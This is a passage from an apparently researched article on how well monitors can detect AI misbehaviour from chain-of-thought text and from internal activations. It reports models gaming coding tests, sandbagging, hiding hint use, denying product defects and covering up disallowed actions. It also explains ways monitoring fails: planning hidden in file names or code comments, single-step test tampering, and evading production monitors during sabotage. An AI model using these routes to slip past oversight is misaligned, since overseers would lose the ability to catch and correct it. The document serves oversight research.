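| Tower of London planning puzzles | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The horizons range from 15 seconds to more than two and a half hours, so the amount of reasoning in a minute of human work varies. On the sabotage task, people probably spend much of their time reading the record, while a model reads all of it in parallel. The long horizon on that task is therefore weak evidence of how many steps Astra can take in sequence. Astra also did no better on the task than GPT-5.5.

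Something similar may happen in mathematics. A student can spend most of 40 minutes on approaches that don't work, while a model that recognizes the type of problem can skip them and might only have to carry out a short solution. Without contamination, this would still be a real ability, but not the same as doing 40 minutes of a student's reasoning step by step.

Competition problems also state nearly everything the solver needs, like the lookup questions with facts in the prompt, which Astra answered perfectly with up to ten hops. Chains of recalled facts are harder, and Astra got only 20% on Subramani's question that started from Albert Einstein's birth city. A model can therefore have a horizon of tens of minutes in mathematics and still fail to combine half a dozen facts it probably knows. The mathematics result is good evidence that unwritten reasoning is improving quickly, but a poor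 predictor of how many recalled facts a model can link.

It carries over to planning even less directly. Astra's horizon was only 17 seconds on Tower of London puzzles, a psychological test of planning in which the solver finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of balls. The horizon was little more than a minute on chess and sudoku, which also require the solver to keep track of how one choice affects the next. These results may understate Astra's ability, because people can see the board while the model probably has to reconstruct it from text. Still, these puzzles are closer to planning than competition problems are, and Astra's horizons on them are much shorter.

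Planning misbehaviour would take more verbal reasoning than solving a board puzzle. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 92% on numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. This suggests that the gains extend to the kind of thinking that worries safety researchers. But each question already describes the situation and requires a single number as the answer. A model planning a real deception would first have to notice the opportunity and come up with the options.

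Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for some one-off decisions, such as whether to obey an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They doubted it was enough for long-term plans to gain power, such as deciding to cooperate secretly with other copies of the model. They expected 25 minutes to allow much more subversion. Astra has probably reached 25 minutes on some mathematics, but its results on the puzzles are no evidence that it can plan for that long without writing.

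A commenter on the Astra estimates pointed out that a model doesn't have to do all its planning at once. During a long task, it could repeatedly reason for the equivalent of a few minutes without writing anything down. The layer order limits this, because a conclusion reached in a late layer can return to the first layers only through a token. But an agent writes many tokens besides its chain of thought, so it could leave an intermediate result in a file name or code comment and use it in a later pass. A monitor would see the file name or comment but might not recognize it as part of a plan.

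## Tests of monitoring by written reasoning

A monitor has less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. How much this matters for safety depends on why researchers expected written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons: a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and it tends to do so on easier ones too.

### The necessity argument

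The claim about hard tasks can support monitoring only with some further premises. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. The most serious harms take long, step-by-step reasoning.
2. A transformer can reason at that length only by writing down intermediate results.
3. A monitor can understand what the model writes.
4. What the model writes includes the part that shows something is wrong.

If all four are true, a monitor that reads the CoT should see signs of any seriously harmful plan.

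Korbak and colleagues think sabotage probably requires difficult reasoning, because a saboteur has to plan ahead and avoid detection. They think the same of a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. They argue that a model has to write out difficult reasoning because, in its architecture, written tokens serve as working memory. They expect people to be able to read that reasoning because models learn from human text in pretraining and so tend to use words as people do. But they don't claim that the incriminating part has to be in the text.

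Latent reasoning mainly weakens the second premise. Any transformer with a fixed number of layers can still do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass, but that limit is higher than it was. If a model can solve some problems in one pass that take a person many minutes, fewer tasks require written reasoning, and the argument applies only to harms that require even harder reasoning.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues also said that existing models were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack, even without safeguards. That claim is out of date, because OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The argument now has to hold for models that could do serious damage.

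Once a model learns to do a task without writing out its reasoning, monitoring relies only on the model's habit of writing it out anyway. This habit has been surprisingly helpful. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. But nothing in the architecture guarantees the habit, and they point out that a penalty on long reasoning could weaken it, as could a model's awareness that someone is reading.

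### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first had done. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), lists 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

In some tests, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. In others, they use mathematics or physics problems with only a few known solutions and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the model's reasoning. The rest concern a property of the result that the researchers can verify themselves. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the code still passes its tests, the model must have cheated.

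The score is

monitorability = TPR × TNR

where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

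Guan and colleagues chose the monitorability score over the more common F1 score because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of transcripts that contain misbehavior and 99% of those that don't. Its F1 score is 0.99 if half the transcripts contain misbehavior, but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred does. Its monitorability score is 0.98 in both cases.

The hint tests need an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the answers that match it. Guan and colleagues give full marks for sensitivity to any monitor that flags at least this share. But if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options, the hint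 caused 94% of the matching answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the measure is an upper limit on the share of such cases a monitor catches, and it also gives a lower limit. The scores for mathematics and physics are also inflated because those tests have no clear negative cases, so the researchers set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much a monitor would miss in practice.

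Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only the model's actions and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues concluded that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Exceptions included a test of whether a model sides with the user when judging a real-life dispute, where OpenAI reports very low monitorability.

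The same model was generally easier to monitor when the researchers set it to reason for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can come close to the ability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and be much easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each size of model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

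Asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also improved the scores. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before it replied, and the replies alone helped less.

Guan and colleagues tested models on tasks made impossible by missing information or broken tools, where a model may falsely say that it finished. They found that the monitor missed some real lies, and they point out that such a lie is simple and probably takes no written reasoning. In the other tests with a checkable result, the only misses they found seemed to come from wrong labels. This fits the necessity argument, but it doesn't show that the models had to write the reasoning that gave them away, since many may have written it out of habit.

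### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Experiments with hints test whether a model's chain of thought (CoT) mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the CoT mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

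These rates are low, but following a hint is very easy, since the model only has to read "the answer is A" and choose A. Like Claude's mistaken account of its own addition, the result shows that a model's explanation can leave out the real cause of an answer. It is weak evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) compares how models use simple and complex hints. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing it. When a hint was complex enough that using it took real work, undisclosed use fell to near the level expected without any hint. This is some of the best evidence for the necessity argument, but which hints count as complex depends on the model. A hint that required written reasoning in 2025 may not require it for a model like Astra.

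The simple version of the test has also become less useful, because it can test disclosure only when a model uses the hint. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints in its prompts much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all.

### Whether a CoT can be faithful without mentioning the hint

Researchers call a CoT faithful if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a CoT unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention a hint. They argue that a short text can't record everything that influenced an answer, so a CoT may be incomplete without being false.

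They first repeated the usual test on three small open models. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the CoT didn't mention it. They then applied other tests to these CoTs. In one, they replaced the whole CoT with three dots, which changed the answer for more than 20% of the CoTs in many settings, and for 60% in one. Those CoTs had affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

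To separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the text, they ran the original question again with the CoT that the model had written after seeing the hint:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | question, CoT written with hint) − p(hinted answer | question, CoT written without hint)

Neither prompt contains the hint, so any difference comes from the text. If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% in one case and 30% in the other, the text accounts for a rise of 20 percentage points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, all three models showed a clear indirect effect on every dataset. The CoT therefore partly determined the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

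This is a good reply to the claim that such text has no effect on the answer, but it is less reassuring for monitoring. The CoT can lead the model to the hinted answer through ordinary-looking reasons, without showing the reader that a hint was behind them. A CoT can therefore be faithful in Zaman and Srivastava's causal sense and still hide what the monitor is looking for.

They also sampled many CoTs for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate with 16 samples rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With two subtler kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference for these models. The rate can be high even when single CoTs rarely mention the hint. If each CoT had only a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one in 16 would do so about 81% of the time. This matters because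 a monitor in deployment reads the one CoT that the model wrote before it acted.

Another weakness is that the model they used to judge whether a CoT mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated two of the other tests using only CoTs that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Monitoring may not require a complete record of the reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the CoT as a scratchpad and reports experiments suggesting that it might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

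Wang (2026) poses a more general challenge in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper from April. Wang compares three accounts of what drives a model's reasoning: the content of the written text, the sequence of hidden states, or the extra computation alone. Wang favours the hidden states, which can encode whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning. Researchers can also improve a model's reasoning by steering a few internal features, without asking for a CoT.

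Wang calls this a default working hypothesis and acknowledges that many of the experiments changed more than one of the three things at once. The three are especially hard to separate in an ordinary transformer, where writing more also adds serial computation. But the orientation experiments described earlier show that the written content can be essential.

Monitoring could still work even if Wang is right, because a chain of thought can be a partial record of the hidden reasoning and still contain what a monitor needs. Wang accepts that a chain of thought is most monitorable when the harmful behaviour requires step-by-step computation, which is the case Korbak and colleagues rely on.

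### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues wrote that the trends they had seen gave no particular reason for worry. Less than nine months later, OpenAI used their test suite, with some additions, to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol monitored both models.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of CoT, with a smaller gap for long ones |
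| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the fall in CoT monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its CoTs were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. At a medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long CoTs of the same length.

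OpenAI's explanation is that Astra has less need and less inclination to write down its reasoning. If so, both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for relying on monitors have weakened. Astra can also control what it writes in its CoT much better than earlier models. OpenAI is confident that the new architecture didn't cause this greater control, but found that it correlates with greater ability to answer without written reasoning.

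In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one of them, the model has to give a diagnosis, and the prompt sometimes includes the patient's own opinion. That opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT seemed unrelated to the opinion. Surprisingly, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could find the opinion mentioned in the answer when the CoT left it out.

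When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions missed almost nothing, though Astra sometimes evaded other monitors, including those OpenAI uses in production. The first monitor was built for that environment and tuned to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Its success shows that Astra's reasoning and actions usually contained evidence of the sabotage, but not that a monitor reading ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is innocent, would find such evidence without raising too many false alarms. The fall in scores for monitors that saw everything is another reason for caution.

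OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on CoT monitoring "is progressively diminishing".

Pachocki gives three causes. The first, and the only one that involves latent reasoning, is that better pretraining has made models much smarter without any written reasoning. The second is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning process. The third is that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI tries not to train on the CoT itself, so that a model has no incentive to hide anything there, but it has to supervise many of those messages.

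Supervising only a model's outputs can also make its chain of thought (CoT) less useful for monitoring. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. A safe-looking CoT can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces the CoT along with the output. The paper's two countermeasures improved the tradeoff between monitorability and performance.

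### Do only short tasks escape notice?

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task depends on inside unrelated text. From this, OpenAI infers that the risk of a model evading monitoring may be largely limited to tasks it can complete without a chain of thought. This is reassuring if such tasks are too short for a model to do much harm.

But this reassurance applies to whole tasks, and the harmful part of a task can be much shorter than the rest. An agent rewriting a large program may have to write out hundreds of steps, but it may need only a single inference to decide to tamper with a test it can't pass.

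Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put this point mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the CoT, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor wants to detect. The information that the CoT gives about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is information about everything else in the output. If a model needs its CoT for a task, the left side must be greater than zero, but all of that information could be in the second term.

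For example, suppose the agent chooses among eight equally likely designs for the program and independently has an even chance of tampering with the tests. Identifying the design takes three bits of information, and identifying whether the agent tampered takes one. If the CoT explains the design but never mentions the tests, it provides three bits about the output and none about the tampering.

Anwar and colleagues also show that the most accuracy a monitor can gain from the CoT, compared with reading only the prompt, is

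gain ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

with information measured in natural units. In the example, this is zero. The agent had to write a long CoT, and the best possible monitor would learn nothing from it about the tampering.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Astra's diagnoses are a real case with the same structure, since Astra wrote at length but left out something that influenced its answer. That influence was harmless, and OpenAI hadn't told Astra to hide it.

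The reassurance is stronger when the difficult part of the task is also the harmful part. To break into a well-defended network, an agent may have to try many approaches and keep track of what each one revealed. Those steps are the attack, so any notes the agent writes about them are evidence of it. A long deception might be similar, because the deceiver has to remember what it told each person. But an agent can often reread its own earlier messages, so it may not need separate notes about its lies.

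A long task also gives a monitor more chances to catch harmful behavior. If an agent makes 20 harmful choices and has a 10% chance of writing about each, it has an 88% chance of writing about at least one. This assumes the omissions are independent, but a model that has learned never to mention a certain kind of choice will leave it out all 20 times.

Monitors can also look at a model's actions. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without any CoT. Subtle misbehaviour is harder to detect. If a model deliberately does poor work on a safety study, its output may look like an honest mistake, and only its reasoning could show the difference. The harmful decision can also be short even when the work around it is long. The claim that only short tasks escape notice is therefore reasonable for something like a cyberattack, but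 weak for dishonest work on a legitimate task.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

If developers can train a model in ways that make its CoT less informative, they may also be able to train it in the other direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried this with a reward for CoTs that help to predict the model's output. They sample several CoTs and outputs for the same prompt, and give each pair a reward of

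r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

Here x is the prompt, z is the CoT, o is the output and |o| is its length in tokens. The term p(o | x, z) is the probability of the output given its own CoT, and p̄(o | x) is its probability averaged over the sampled CoTs.

Suppose a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the output were equally likely after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero, because reading the CoT wouldn't help predict the output.

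A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its CoTs to its outputs. To discourage this, the method penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. It also focuses on the least informative CoTs, so that the model can't improve its average by making already informative ones more informative. The method doesn't use a monitor, so training doesn't reward the model for fooling a particular one.

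The researchers made several models harder to monitor, then tried to repair them. The table shows two of these repairs. "Caught" is the share of the remaining misbehaviour that a CoT monitor detected.

| Model | Misbehaved before | Misbehaved after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, cheating on coding tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, denying product defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

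The coding monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, but its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer text explains little of the gain. When the researchers rewarded a model just for writing more, it produced CoTs of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

Both models also misbehaved much less, although the reward contained no labels for good or bad behaviour. Anwar and colleagues found that most of the coding model's improvement came from writing different CoTs, which led to honest programs. This is welcome, but it means the training changed what the model does as well as what it reveals.

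A third experiment applied the repair to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained to write shorter CoTs. That training had lowered another model's ratings of how complete and readable its reasoning was. The repair recovered 56% of the average loss on one set of science questions, 42% on a broader set and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping most of the reduction in length. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for these results.

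The method also made an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model easier to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from part of the model's CoT whether it would give an unsafe answer. The evidence that the method increased the effect of written reasoning on undamaged models' answers was weaker. For example, the share of CoTs with at least one step that clearly mattered rose from 42% to 45% on science questions, well within the margin of error.

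*Learning to Be Monitored* reports that three other training methods each raised measured monitorability for several models and monitors. Some of these methods teach a model to describe how a change in its prompt affected its answer. Zaman and Srivastava warn against optimizing models to mention artificial hints, since a model could learn to do this without becoming more open about influences that matter. A reward for informative CoTs avoids this problem because it doesn't specify what the model should disclose.

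But it also has a gap, because the theory behind it assumes that the property being monitored can be determined from the prompt and the output. These can show whether a program cheats on its tests, but not whether a model did poor work on purpose, since a deliberate error and an honest one can be identical. A CoT could therefore predict such an output perfectly without revealing why the model produced it.

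Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade the monitor, especially as models do more without writing. They cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Training of this kind may make a model more likely to write out its reasoning, but the model would still be able to do some of that reasoning without writing.

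## Reading the unwritten steps from internal activity

If a model uses Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down, a monitor with access to the model's hidden states may still detect it. Researchers have already detected Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and small open models, but they knew what to look for and had only a short prompt to search. A practical monitor has to follow a model through thousands of tokens, often without knowing which concept matters, and raise few enough false alarms that people can investigate its alerts. Only the developer can run such a monitor on a closed model.

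### What different tools can catch

Attribution graphs are slow to label and fail on long prompts, so they are most useful after an incident, when investigators already know which output to explain.

A probe takes much less compute. Once researchers have trained one on labelled hidden states, a developer can run it on every token with little extra computation. But it detects only the concept it was trained on, so a probe for tampering with tests would probably miss an agent copying its own weights.

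Other tools translate hidden states into words, so researchers don't have to choose which concept to look for in advance. The simplest give a ranked list of single words and need little more than a matrix multiplication at each layer. The most elaborate have another language model write a description of each hidden state, which takes far more computation.

### Probing for an answer before the model writes it

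In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a probe can predict a reasoning model's answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict the final choice from the first part of the chain of thought. The probe read the hidden states, while a CoT monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. The monitor had to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to an answer.

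Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's hidden state, did little better than guessing. The successful probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to the informative ones. A monitor for long tasks will probably need something similar, because the evidence may appear at only a few tokens.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe predicted the answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. The researchers compared how quickly each one's accuracy rose as the model wrote more. A difference near zero means the two improved at the same pace.

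| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed its written reasoning to reach an answer. The evidence for GPT-OSS is less clear because about half the difference remained.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided. That term may be too strong, because a model with a likely answer can still use the text to check it. The "N/A" rule also keeps the monitor's early scores low, even if the text contains hints. Still, the probe often detected information that had not yet appeared in the text.

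This probe only had to choose between four answers, and every completed response supplied a training label. Training a probe that detects misbehaviour requires examples of misbehaviour, and developers may have few realistic ones.

### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, mentioned earlier in connection with Gemma, doesn't need labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

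J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(Norm(J(ℓ) h) · W)

Here p ranks the words that the hidden state h would make the model more likely to output, now or later, in an average context. Without J(ℓ), the second formula is the logit lens.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

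They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Two-hop questions are useful for checking a lens because researchers know both the correct intermediate step and the answer each replacement should produce.

These results could be misleading if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer, "8". But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the models seem to have identified the animal before working out its number of legs.

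The lens reads at most about 10% of the variance in a model's hidden states. That part matters a great deal for two-hop questions, but much less for some other tasks. For example, Claude can continue a text with lines of a fixed width and break each line in about the right place, which requires tracking the line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and changing the count in the directions that the lens reads did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change shifted the answer from 46 to 65.

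Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens captures flexible reasoning but can miss automatic processing. This limits how much a monitor can rely on a clean reading. If training repeatedly rewarded a model for the same kind of cheating, the cheating might become automatic, and the lens might not detect it.

The lens has nevertheless shown warning signs that did not appear in a model's output. In safety tests, it showed the words "leverage" and "manipulation" during strategic deliberation, and "fake" or "fictional" when a model seemed to recognize a test. Suppressing these signs of recognition sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

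Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version, the J++ lens, which groups similar hidden states and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original.

### Decoding computation behind a row of dots

Filler tokens are an extreme test for a monitor because their text contains no information about the reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots*, from July 2026, recovers intermediate values from the hidden states at these tokens in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler helped both models on all four tasks. On systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

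A model can also write the filler itself. The researchers told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler. It produced its own filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

To decode the filler, the researchers apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. They then give each word v a score:

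S(v) = Σ [p(v | ℓ, t) − p̄(v | ℓ, t)]

The sum runs over layers ℓ and filler positions t, and p̄ is the word's average probability across all the questions. Subtracting this average removes words that rank highly whatever the question. A judge language model then receives the 50 highest-scoring words, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the original model was computing.

The table shows how often the correct intermediate value was among the top two words, or among the judge's top two guesses. For sums of two facts, both values had to be in the top two. The figures cover only questions the model answered correctly.

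| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| A letter in the name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| A letter in the name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
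| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Some of the judge's success may come from its own knowledge. When the researchers replaced both correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's word lists with random ones, Sonnet still named the correct pair 39% of the time. Presumably it could see a word like "tungsten" and recall the atomic number. The equations use meaningless variable names and random numbers, which give a judge no such clues. The 82% recovered from them without a judge is therefore the strongest evidence that the method reads values from the model.

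To test whether the model used these values, the researchers ran pairs of questions that differed in one fact. In one run, they replaced what later tokens read from the filler positions with the corresponding data from the other run. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, though the model gave it as its answer only 13% of the time. In sums of two facts, replacing the data from just the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing it for all the filler. The readable values therefore influenced the answer, but the model could also draw on information elsewhere.

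The readings also showed where the reasoning failed. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but their total was not. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers with or without filler. This fits the theoretical result that filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds no depth.

### Describing a hidden state in sentences

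A list of words can include "Texas", but it can't easily express an idea like "the reviewer will not open this file". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to produce fuller descriptions. One copy turns a hidden state h into text. The other sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the hidden state:

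h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. A description that mentions Texas should allow a better reconstruction than one that mentions only an unspecified place, so training tends to make the descriptions more informative.

Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and those with access to the method's descriptions did better than the baselines.

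But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or readable. The describing model could invent plausible details, or the two copies could use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the Dallas graph, long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

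One of Lindsey's reasons for reading models' internal activity is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Lindsey says that monitors based on internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, though they can already help find problems that a monitor reading only text might miss. For now, they can only supplement CoT monitoring.

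Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers are less pessimistic about complete explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, a monitor would still have to work out what many neurons are doing together during a long task.

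### Counting false alarms

On a two-hop question, researchers can compare a reading with the known intermediate step. In ordinary use, a monitor has no such answer key, and nearly everything it reads is innocent. The share of its alarms that are real is

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

where b is the share of cases that involve misbehaviour, TPR is again the true positive rate, and FPR is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of innocent ones. In a million actions, it would raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If it flagged only 0.01% of innocent actions, there would be about 100 false alarms, which people could realistically check.

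The decoding accuracies in the table don't measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms, because every case contained a value to find. To measure that, developers also need to run the monitor on many innocent transcripts, including ones that mention the concepts it looks for.

Those transcripts matter because a concept can be present for innocent reasons. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept appeared in the lens more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. The lens also showed a model recognizing that suspicious search results contained an attempt to hijack it. A monitor that flagged every sign of trickery could therefore raise an alarm because the model had noticed such an attempt.

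Intervention can help identify which flagged concepts affect the model's behaviour. If suppressing a concept changes what the model does, the concept probably mattered. In one test, the lens showed "Spanish" while Claude continued a Spanish text. The reading was correct, but it did not explain the continuation, which stayed the same when "Spanish" was replaced with "French".

### Looped models and hidden intentions

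These methods remain untested on looped frontier models. When the same layer runs several times before each token, its hidden states may mean something different on each pass. A lens might need a separate J for every pass, and a probe trained on a model running two loops might fail when the model runs four.

Looping could also make some steps easier to read. In the small looped model described earlier, the representation of an inferred entity was similar to that of its written name, which should help a lens recognize it. But outsiders can't test this on GPT-6 Astra.

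The filler experiments looked for numbers and names that the models had no incentive to hide. They did not test for harmful intentions. *Reading Between the Dots* acknowledges that a goal or an intent to deceive would be harder to recover, and leaves open whether its method would work on a model trained to evade it.

Ordinary training can also change what a lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted it, and the model behaved better. Suppressing those words largely undid the improvement, so in this case the reading reflected a real change. A developer who trained a model directly to produce reassuring readings would have less reason to trust them.
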